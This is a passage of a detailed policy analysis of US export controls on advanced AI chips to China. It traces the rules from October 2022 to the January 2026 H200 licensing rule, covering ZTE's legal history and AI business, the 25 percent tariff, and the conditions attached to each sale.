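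The government can legally keep ZTE's equipment out of American networks while letting Nvidia sell ZTE some of its most powerful chips, because the two policies address different risks. The FCC's rules and the purchasing rules address the risk that equipment inside the United States could help a foreign government spy on Americans or disrupt their communications. An H200 in a Chinese data centre does not pose that risk. Export controls address what a foreign buyer might do with American technology, and BIS decides that question under a different law. The rule on federal contractors does not stop Nvidia either, since selling chips to ZTE does not involve using ZTE's equipment.

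The policies rest partly on the same evidence. Officials who think the Chinese government could direct ZTE to misuse a phone network have reason to ask whether it could also direct ZTE to hand over computing power. BIS can consider that when it reviews an application, but an FCC designation does not require BIS to refuse.

### The bribery investigation

In December 2025 the Reuters article *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025) reported a more immediate legal problem: the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win telecommunications contracts in South America and elsewhere. One of the article's two unnamed sources mentioned Venezuela. The relevant law is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids giving foreign officials anything of value to obtain business.

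Officials were working on a settlement of more than $1 billion, and one source thought it might reach $2 billion or more. ZTE had earned $1.16 billion the previous year. The company confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it was in "ongoing communication" with the Justice Department and said it had zero tolerance for corruption. Its Hong Kong shares fell more than 12 percent. The existence of the investigation does not depend on the unnamed sources, though the settlement amounts and the details of the alleged conduct do.

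ZTE had faced similar suspicions before. In 2015, Norway's state pension fund said the company was linked to corruption allegations in 18 countries. Ten of those countries had opened investigations. The fund's ethics council recommended excluding ZTE from the fund.

The report matters for the H200 licence because one source told Freifeld and Lynch that the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement. Bribery is not an export offence, so the link to the agreement is probably ZTE's guilty plea, in which it promised to commit no felony while on probation. The most recent suspected act dated from 2018, and it may matter whether it came before or after the agreement took effect that June.

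Without a settlement, the United States could bring back the ban. ZTE was still buying from Qualcomm, Intel, AMD and other American companies at the time, so the threat was serious. A settlement would also need the Chinese government's approval, according to the sources, so Washington and Beijing could bargain over this case too.

There is no public sign that the two sides had settled by mid-2026. ZTE's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026), published on 21 August, recorded non-operating expenses of 113 million renminbi (about $16 million) for the first half of the year. A billion-dollar penalty would normally appear there, so ZTE had probably not paid or set aside that much in those six months. The company also reported no material litigation under stock-exchange rules, but an investigation that has not reached court does not necessarily count as litigation.

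A long delay would fit the wider pattern in foreign-bribery enforcement. *FCPA Summer Review 2026*, a survey of cases by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, described enforcement in the second quarter as slow and focused on individuals. Three more lawyers announced in June that they were leaving the Justice Department's foreign-bribery unit, though the department was also hiring.

Commerce cleared a sale to ZTE about seven months after a source said it was reviewing whether ZTE was in breach. The department had declined to confirm or deny any investigation. It may have found no breach by July 2026, or it may have thought that an open review should not hold up a licence. Either position is defensible, but the department has not said publicly which it took.

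### The Entity List and the Pentagon's list

BIS removed ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun from the Entity List in March 2017 and does not appear to have put ZTE back on it since. If Kangxun had still been listed on the 2016 terms, BIS would have reviewed the sale under a presumption of denial, even though the H200 itself qualified for case-by-case review. BIS could still have approved the sale, but only as an exception to that policy.

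ZTE also does not appear to have been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies in July 2026. Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has been unable to contract directly with companies on that list, so it too mainly restricts government purchasing. A listing does not by itself require an export licence or lead to a refusal. But it would have made the application harder to defend, because the government did not want H200s to reach China's military and Nvidia had to vet its customers.

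ZTE's ownership raises that concern whether or not the company is listed. ZTE says that Zhang Hong, one of its non-executive directors, is also a director and the chief accountant of CASIC Shenzhen. That company belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker that the Pentagon put on its list in 2021. Another ZTE director, Yan Junwu, is deputy dean of a state aerospace electronics institute. These links are a reason to check who uses the H200s, though they do not show that ZTE would give the military access to them.

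### What ZTE does in AI

ZTE (2026) reported revenue of 78.0 billion renminbi (about $11 billion) for the first half of 2026. Computing equipment brought in 35.1 percent of this, or about 27 billion renminbi, and revenue from it had grown by more than 55 percent in a year. Revenue from servers and storage rose by nearly 60 percent, and revenue from data-centre equipment by over 90 percent.

The shift to computing was still accelerating. Converge Digest (2026) reported that computing made up 27 percent of revenue in the first quarter. Its half-year share was 35.1 percent, which implies about 42 percent in the second quarter. The category includes ordinary servers and storage as well as AI systems, so AI's share of revenue is smaller than these figures.

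ZTE's results by type of customer show why it needed the growth, and what it cost:

| Business, first half of 2026 | Revenue (billion renminbi) | Change in a year | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone carriers' networks | 31.8 | −9.4% | 38.1% |
| Government and corporate | 27.6 | +43.5% | 15.8% |
| Consumer | 18.6 | +8.1% | 18.4% |

Chinese carriers have built most of their 5G networks and are spending less on them. ZTE replaced the lost sales by selling servers to internet companies, banks and power companies, but it makes much less profit on each renminbi of server revenue. Its net profit fell by 46 percent even though its revenue reached a record.

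ZTE's largest AI product is a "SuperPOD", a cabinet that holds up to 128 AI chips and connects them without cables. Customers can join cabinets into a system of 16,000 chips. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s, which have the same processor as the H200. Developers of the biggest models now use far more chips. ZTE designed the cabinet to take processors from different makers, and says delivery takes three to six months once the specification is agreed.

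ZTE also makes network switches that connect AI clusters of 100 to 10,000 chips, and its data-centre business has installed more than 400,000 racks in over 500 projects worldwide. Its AI Booster software divides work among different kinds of chips and supports more than 200 AI models. ZTE would therefore not need to learn how to run a large computing system before using H200s, although it would still have to fit them into its designs.

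ZTE has designed chips since 1996, but mostly for different uses from the H200's. Its half-year report describes processors for networks and cars, chips that move data inside data centres, and chips for optical equipment, but does not present any of them as a rival to the H200 for training large models. One piece of ZTE network equipment includes an AI card meant for running small models close to the user. The card is rated at 100 trillion operations per second, which is about a twentieth of the H200's speed if the figure refers to 8-bit numbers.

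ZTE therefore depends on other companies' chips for large AI systems. It claims a leading position in China in servers for the "CUDA-like" ecosystem. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and "CUDA-like" appears to refer to other makers' chips that work with similar software. Customers who already program with such software could probably move to an H200 fairly easily.

ZTE also develops its own AI models, called Nebula, which include a general model and versions for research, telecommunications and industry. It has built a system called Co-Claw that uses such models to run AI agents for office and engineering tasks. ZTE's own staff use Co-Claw, and the company sells it to other companies. ZTE could use H200s to train new Nebula models or to run Co-Claw for many users at once.

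The half-year report does not state how much computing power the Nebula models need, but ZTE's server business could probably use far more chips than its own research. The licence names Kangxun, which bought the American parts for ZTE's Iranian networks. If Kangxun still purchases for the whole group, its name does not show whether the H200s are meant for ZTE's laboratories, its data centres or servers for its customers. Export law treats internal use and resale differently, because reselling the chips to a customer whom the licence does not allow would be diversion.

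## From a ban to permission: US chip rules for China, 2022 to December 2025

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of the best AI chips to every buyer in China, so ZTE's removal from the Entity List more than five years earlier no longer helped it buy them. BIS tightened the controls in 2023, and the Trump administration tightened them again in April 2025. But by December 2025 President Trump was ready to let approved Chinese companies buy a chip whose performance was more than three times the main limit.

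### October 2022: two limits at once

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

- Its computing power, on the measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), came to 4,800 or more. A chip reached this with 300 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.
- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from its working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

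Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, only just met the thresholds for the ban. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The rules included the second condition because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip handles part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

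BIS would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. It also said that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made it harder to tell which goods were meant for military use. That argument is hard to reconcile with any later policy of approving Chinese customers one by one, which assumes that officials can tell civilian from military use.

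Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a broader aim in a speech three weeks before the rule. He said the United States used to think it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for advanced chips he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the think tank CSIS, also identified a commercial aim of limiting American firms' losses by letting them go on selling China less advanced chips.

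Nvidia soon had chips it could sell under the new rule. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the links and left the computing speed alone. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

For several months in 2023, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H800 without a licence. Khan and colleagues list the H800 and the H200 at the same 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second. The H200 is often described, by McGuire among others, as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. It has more memory and faster links than the H800, but by those figures it is no faster at 8-bit computation.

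### October 2023: closing the gap

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a revision on 17 October 2023. It had learned that chips outside the controls could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped the condition on links between chips. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that condition, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Under the new rule, the H800 was far over the limit.

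The revision gave TPP its name and a clearer definition, and added a limit on performance density, or TPP per square millimetre. For data-centre chips going to China, the limits were:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
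| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

Without a density limit, a Chinese company could have bought enough small chips to match a restricted one. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest that factories can make in one piece, has a density of 5.92. If the manufacturer cuts the design in half, each half has a TPP of 2,400, but its density is still 5.92, so the rule still covers it.

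BIS also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies operating abroad, because Chinese firms had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The stated reasons were still military. BIS was most worried about chips that could train the largest AI models, because it thought those models could help with targeting, cyber attacks and weapons design.

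Nvidia responded with the H20, which used the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the computing circuitry switched off. Its TPP is just below the 2,400 line, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which a chip under that line would require notification. Nvidia could therefore ship the H20 to China without telling BIS. Tom's Hardware reported that the H20 ran AI work between 3.3 and 6.69 times slower than the H100.

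The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it. The H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it was still good at running existing models. Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. Khan and colleagues estimate H20 production at about 1 million chips in 2024 and 460,000 in 2025.

BIS had closed one gap but left another that was arguably less serious when it wrote the rule, because the main worry in 2023 was training models. Running them became a more pressing concern as developers began to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question.

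### April 2025: a licence for the H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send H20 chips to China, and on 14 April it told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

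BIS did not publish this limit in its regulations. McGuire wrote that the administration had privately told the leading chip companies that the controls now covered any chip with a memory bandwidth above 1.1 terabytes per second, regardless of its TPP. The H20's bandwidth was more than three times that. An unpublished rule can take effect quickly, but it is hard for outsiders to check, and officials can drop it without announcing the change.

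The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rule had already restricted goods for supercomputers in China, even where the individual chips were legal. A group quoted by Reuters in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* said that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer restrictions, and that DeepSeek's training system probably breached them too. These were the group's allegations, not findings by BIS, but they show why a limit on individual chips seemed inadequate, since enough legal chips can be combined into the kind of supercomputer the rule was meant to prevent.

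This was formally a licence requirement rather than a ban, but Nvidia treated the market as closed. It first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for H20s it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect.

### July 2025: the reversal

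Three months after imposing the licence requirement, the administration said it would approve licences for the H20 and for the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The requirement stayed in place.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the decision in an interview with CNBC. He described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also connected the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Officials did not say that the supercomputer risk had gone away.

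The argument about dependence resembled one that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made for years. According to Fortune (2025), he complained that export controls encouraged Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in this view, though it could still be right.

Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said the administration would still keep tight controls on the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and would not automatically approve every H20 export, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Still Planning to Deny China ‘Highest-End’ Chip Tech* (2025).

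### August 2025: 15 percent of revenue

In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China in return for export licences. The Financial Times, quoted in Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025), reported that no American company had ever agreed to such terms. At Nvidia's earlier rate of $4.6 billion in H20 sales a quarter, the government's quarterly share would have been about $690 million.

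According to The UnPopulist's *Trump's Unconstitutional Demand to Chipmakers to Fork Over Profits to Uncle Sam*, Trump recalled telling Huang that he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something" in return for releasing the H20. He also called the chip "obsolete". If it was, the security case for controlling it or charging for its release was weak, but if it was still advanced enough to be dangerous, the payment did nothing to reduce that danger.

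Lawyers and former officials raised two objections. One rests on the Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government can charge exporters for a service, such as the use of a port, but the charge has to match the service. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* notes that in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a fee on cargo leaving American ports because it had the features of a tax. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western interviewed by Fortune (2025), could not see how anyone could call the 15 percent a user fee.

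The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified a weakness in this objection. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and if they go from there to China without passing through the United States, they are arguably not "exported from any State".

The other objection applies wherever the chips are made. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration of any application for a license", according to former officials cited in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Members of Congress cited both the Act and the Constitution in a September letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025).

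A possible defence is that the payment was voluntary. One BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not list it as a condition, and Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) suggested such deals might technically survive legal scrutiny. But the defence looks weak, because Trump had said publicly that he asked for the money in exchange for the release. The bigger practical obstacle to a challenge was finding a plaintiff, since the companies that paid were best placed to sue but wanted the licences.

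Days after confirming the arrangement, the White House was still working out how it would operate and whether it was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing*. Khan and colleagues wrote that by December, Washington had approved H20s only in limited quantities and Chinese regulators had blocked their import.

### December 2025: the H200

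In November Trump refused to let Nvidia sell a Blackwell chip to China, probably the B30A, which has roughly half the performance of the flagship B300. A month later he approved the H200 instead, after weeks of deliberation with advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

On 8 December 2025, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had told President Xi that Nvidia could ship H200s "to approved customers in China, and other Countries" (Trump, 2025, *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*). Sales would be subject to "conditions that allow for continued strong National Security", and "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". Trump said Xi had responded positively.

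The post excluded Blackwell and Rubin, the generation due after it. It extended "the same approach" to AMD, Intel and other American companies, and left the details to the Commerce Department. It did not specify a quantity limit, any customers, the conditions, or who would pay the 25 percent. At this point no Chinese company had a right to buy anything, and no published rule had changed.

A White House spokesperson soon explained that the payment would be an import tax, DW reported. The chips would travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, be taxed on arrival, and then go on to China. This route made the payment look less like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids, although it also meant that the chips would certainly be exported from a US state. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that a percentage of sales revenue is still a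 "fee" under the 2018 act, whatever form it takes. The government put the tax and the new licensing policy into effect in January 2026.

Trump also complained that the Biden administration had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. Nvidia's H20 sales show that customers did want at least one of these products. But redesigning its chips for China did cost Nvidia money, and the government restricted the new chips after each of the two redesigns.

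### How large a step it was

The H200's TPP of 15,832 is 6.7 times the H20's and 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. Khan and colleagues say it exceeds the thresholds almost tenfold, which is also correct because they count from 1,600, the level at which the strictest controls begin for a chip as dense as the H200.

About 220,000 H200s would have as much total computing power as all of the roughly 1.46 million H20s that Nvidia produced in 2024 and 2025. Even a number of H200s that seems small compared with the earlier trade could therefore add substantially to Chinese developers' computing power.

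In 8-bit arithmetic, the H200 is only about a fifth slower than the B30A, the refused Blackwell chip. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, while the B30A, at half the B300's speed, would perform about 2,500 trillion. McGuire notes that the H200 also has 20 percent more memory bandwidth. The B30A's speed advantage would grow if developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic. The approved and refused chips thus differ much more clearly in generation than in capability.

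The rules on memory were also inconsistent. The United States bans the export to China of HBM3e, the fast memory in the H200, when sold separately, but McGuire points out that Chinese buyers could now get it inside the finished chip.

### From a fixed limit to a moving one

The 4,800 threshold stayed the same while American chips improved, so the gap it enforced grew. When BIS chose it in 2022, it was about 30 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the H100. By late 2025 it was 12 percent of a Blackwell chip's TPP, using the 8-bit figure of 40,000. This is consistent with a policy meant to hold Chinese computing power below a fixed level and make the American lead as large as possible.

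The H200 has about 40 percent of a Blackwell's TPP, so approving it put Chinese buyers closer to the best American chip than the original threshold was meant to allow, although the H800 had shown how easily Nvidia could get around that threshold. The new limit was based on Nvidia's product generations, with China allowed to buy the previous generation while American customers bought the current one. This was much closer to the approach Sullivan rejected in 2022.

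The purpose of selling chips to China had also changed. The Biden administration had allowed sales of weaker chips mainly to limit the harm to American companies. Lutnick saw sales as a way to keep Chinese developers using American products, and Trump promised jobs and tax revenue as well as national security. Khan and colleagues called H200 exports "a substantial departure" from the Trump administration's own strategy, which seems right, given that it had restricted the much weaker H20 only eight months earlier.

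The two parts of the new approach conflict. To keep Chinese developers dependent, the United States has to offer chips that they prefer to Huawei's, but the better those chips are, the smaller the American lead. A previous generation can also be very capable. Khan and colleagues found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation.

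China would also have to buy the chips to become dependent on them. On the day of the announcement, *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (Reuters, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether the decision would lead to new sales, because Beijing had been telling Chinese companies not to use American technology.

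## The January 2026 rule and the conditions on each sale

President Trump's December 2025 announcement left almost all the terms of H200 sales open. Two documents that took effect on 15 January 2026 settled many of them. In one, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its policy for reviewing licence applications, and in the other, the president put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of chips. The other terms are in the licences, which are confidential.

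The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule without asking for public comment, as export control law allows. Jeffrey Kessler said in the bureau's announcement that controls should change with technology, and that selling the H200 to China on these terms would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

### Which chips qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify for case-by-case review because they fall below its limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth.

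| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B300) | at least 40,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 20,900. That is within half a percent of the 21,000 limit, so BIS probably chose the limit to fit AMD's chip. The H200 would have qualified under a much lower limit.

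The B30A, probably the cut-down Blackwell chip that Trump refused to release in November 2025, might also have qualified under the limits alone. Its TPP is about 20,000 based on its 8-bit speed, and its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second. Its official TPP could be higher if its 4-bit speed gives a larger result.

But BIS limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. It also tied the quantity that can go to China to the quantity that American customers have received. A chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero. Nvidia's earlier approach of designing slower chips for the Chinese market, such as the A800, H800 and H20, therefore doesn't work under this policy.

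Only exports from the United States qualify under the rule, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's guide. BIS still presumes denial if a seller wants to send the same chip to China from another country, or if a company in China wants to transfer it to another company there. It also presumes denial when a Chinese-headquartered company wants the chips for a site outside China, so ZTE had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia. BIS did not explain why. The earlier concern was that Chinese companies were getting chips through foreign subsidiaries, and BIS seems to have kept the restriction that addressed this while relaxing the one on China itself.

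### What Nvidia has to file

Nvidia, as the exporter, has to file every certification, even when the facts come from the buyer.

| Condition | Source of the facts | How BIS could check |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's specifications, and the number shipped to US customers | Nvidia | Nvidia's data sheets and sales records |
| No delay to US orders and no loss of factory capacity | Nvidia | Order books; production schedules in Taiwan |
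| Exports to China within the 50 percent cap | Nvidia | Sales and export records |
| No military or weapons use, and no user on the Entity List | Nvidia, relying partly on the buyer | Checks against US lists before export; visits to the site afterwards |
| Customer screening and a list of remote users | The buyer | Company registers; the buyer's access records |
| Limits on sharing models trained on the chips | The buyer | The buyer's records; informants |
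| Physical security | The buyer | Visits to the site |
| Performance test | A US laboratory | The laboratory's certificate and samples |

BIS promised to confirm the certifications "routinely", by any method it thinks appropriate. It can check the conditions that concern Nvidia's own business fairly well. To check the others, it has to find out what is happening inside a Chinese data centre, which American officials probably cannot inspect if Beijing objects.

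BIS can approve a licence before it has all the paperwork. An application also qualifies for case-by-case review if the exporter promises to file the certification before the chips leave the United States. A company's name on a licence is therefore weak evidence that the company has already met the conditions.

### American supply and the 50 percent cap

Nvidia must certify that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from an American customer for use in the United States, allowing for normal delivery times. The condition covers all of Nvidia's advanced chips, so Nvidia would have to stop producing H200s for China if that held up American orders for Blackwell chips.

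Nvidia must also certify that making H200s for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. Chips already in stock easily meet this condition, but they could cover only part of Chinese demand. In December 2025 Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures in the Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*.

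To fill the remaining orders, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would have to make more H200s, which are Hopper chips, and it makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related production processes. Whether an American customer would otherwise have got a particular production slot depends on how Nvidia would have divided its production. BIS can ask for the order book, but Nvidia will always know more about the alternatives.

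BIS describes the cap on China's share in two slightly different ways. Its explanation of the rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States. The regulation itself, which is binding, applies the 50 percent limit to total TPP. The two limits are equivalent for a single model such as the H200, because every H200 has the same TPP.

The cap allows one chip to be shipped to China for every two shipped in the United States. American shipments count from the chip's launch up to the date of the application, so Nvidia can include nearly two years of past H200 sales, some from before most American customers moved to Blackwell. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that Nvidia may have sold around 2 million H200s in the United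 States. If that is right, about 1 million could go to China, half of what Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

### Military use and remote access

Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence use or user, and not for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody on the Entity List can take part in the transaction. The same groups must not get remote access to the chips either, since a customer can rent a chip's computing time over the internet.

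To prevent this, BIS relies on "know your customer" procedures, a banking term for checks on who a client really is. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the buyer "will employ rigorous" procedures, but the regulation only requires Nvidia to get a description of them and pass it to BIS. Officials can still refuse an application if the description looks weak, but they have published no standard for judging it.

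Nvidia must also list the buyer's intended cloud customers that are located in, or belong to companies from, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A Chinese cloud company that wants to rent out H200s therefore has to name nearly all the customers who will use them, which is difficult because cloud customers come and go every day.

BIS does not seem to have allowed time for this work. Its paperwork estimate for the rule put the extra burden of 100 more applications a year at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each, which is too little time to compile a large cloud company's customer list, let alone check it.

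A buyer that rents out computing power must meet further conditions. It must not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not already named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. It must also prevent military users and companies on the Entity List from using such a model remotely, directly or indirectly.

These are probably the most ambitious conditions in the rule, because they cover what is produced with the chips as well as the chips themselves. They also fit badly with how Chinese developers work. Alibaba, one of the approved buyers, runs a cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would bar it from publishing the weights of a model trained on H200s without permission from BIS. Even if Alibaba kept the weights private, it would have to stop an army research institute from using the model through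 an ordinary account. The published rule does not deal with these cases in any more detail, though the licences may.

If ZTE rents the chips out through its cloud business, all of these conditions apply. If it only uses them to train its own Nebula models, the limits on sharing weights seem not to apply, but the ban on military use still does.

At a congressional hearing the day after BIS released the rule, Matt Pottinger, a security adviser in Trump's first term, said the ban on military use "would be very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". Jim Costa, a Democratic congressman, found the ban unconvincing given China's policy of joining civilian and military research, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*. Brian Mast, the Republican who chaired the hearing, defended the safeguards, citing the controls on remote access.

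Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, said at the hearing that the rule would create a lot of new work for the Commerce Department and would depend on Chinese buyers telling the truth about their own customers, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

Finer's point applies to ZTE more than to any other known buyer, because ZTE has made false statements to American officials before. ZTE's own lawyers unknowingly passed some of them on, and Nvidia would be in a similar position if a buyer gave it a false customer list. But ZTE has a compliance coordinator with access to its records, and no other buyer is known to have one. BIS may therefore have a better chance of catching a false statement from ZTE than from a buyer such as ByteDance.

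BIS can punish an exporter for a false certification, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, another law firm's guide, warns of "certification risk". Nvidia therefore has a motive to question its customers closely before a sale, but it has much less power to find out what they do with the chips afterwards.

### The laboratory test

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must measure the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, amount of memory and speed of links to other chips, and confirm that all of them are at or below the values Nvidia declared. The laboratory can choose a sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. Nvidia then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

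The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and cannot belong to a Chinese company. It must have no financial stake in the seller, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, and can earn only its fee from the export. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

The test would catch a shipment of faster chips sold as H200s. Nvidia seems unlikely to attempt such a fraud, since the H200 is a standard product with public specifications. BIS said in its announcement that the test would verify the product's "performance and security", but the regulation only describes measurements of performance, and the test does not check who will use the chips.

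But the test does bring the chips into the United States. *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, a February 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, reported that many people saw the test as a way for the government to collect its 25 percent.

### The 25 percent tariff

The administration collects its 25 percent as an import tariff because the law limits export taxes and licence fees. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 through Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports after the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security.

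The tariff is due when Nvidia brings an H200 from Taiwan into the United States for testing. Nvidia confirmed in its report for the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026 that the licence requires an inspection in the United States and that, "as a result", any H200 in the programme is subject to the tariff.

Importers who re-export goods can usually reclaim most of the duty through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules that out. Companies can also avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which counts as outside American customs territory, and re-exporting them from there. BIS's requirement that the laboratory test take place in "the customs territory of the United States" appears to block that route too.

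The tariff covers only chips, and products containing chips, that fall into one of two ranges:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Over 14,000 and under 17,500 | Over 4,500 and under 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Over 20,800 and under 21,100 | Over 5,800 and under 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The older H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its slower memory puts it outside the first range. Blackwell chips are too fast for either range.

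American users of the H200 are mostly exempt from the tariff. The exemptions cover large data centres in the United States, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial products, and government use. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the targeted chips as "not intended for use in the United States". But the proclamation defines an American data centre as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, so an established company with a smaller site might have to pay unless another exemption covers it.

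Trump's proclamation justified the tariff with a finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and depends too much on foreign suppliers. But the tariff exempts most chips for American use and taxes chips on their way to China, which does little to reduce that dependence. It makes much more sense as a way to collect the 25 percent that Trump had announced five weeks earlier.

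The difference might matter to a court, since someone could argue that the import tariff is actually an export tax. Even so, the administration's position is stronger than it was with the 15 percent arrangement of August 2025, because Congress has clearly given the president power to impose tariffs on national-security grounds and the H200 does enter the country.

The tariff may not be exactly 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sale, because customs officials apply the rate to the value of the goods at import, which could be lower than the price the Chinese buyer pays. Nvidia could absorb the tariff or add it to the price.

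### Limits for each buyer, and the distributors

The 50 percent cap applies to the product as a whole, so one large company could in principle buy most of the chips it allows. In March 2026 Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were discussing a separate limit for each company. AMD's MI325 chips would count towards that limit, so a buyer could not double its allowance by ordering from both manufacturers.

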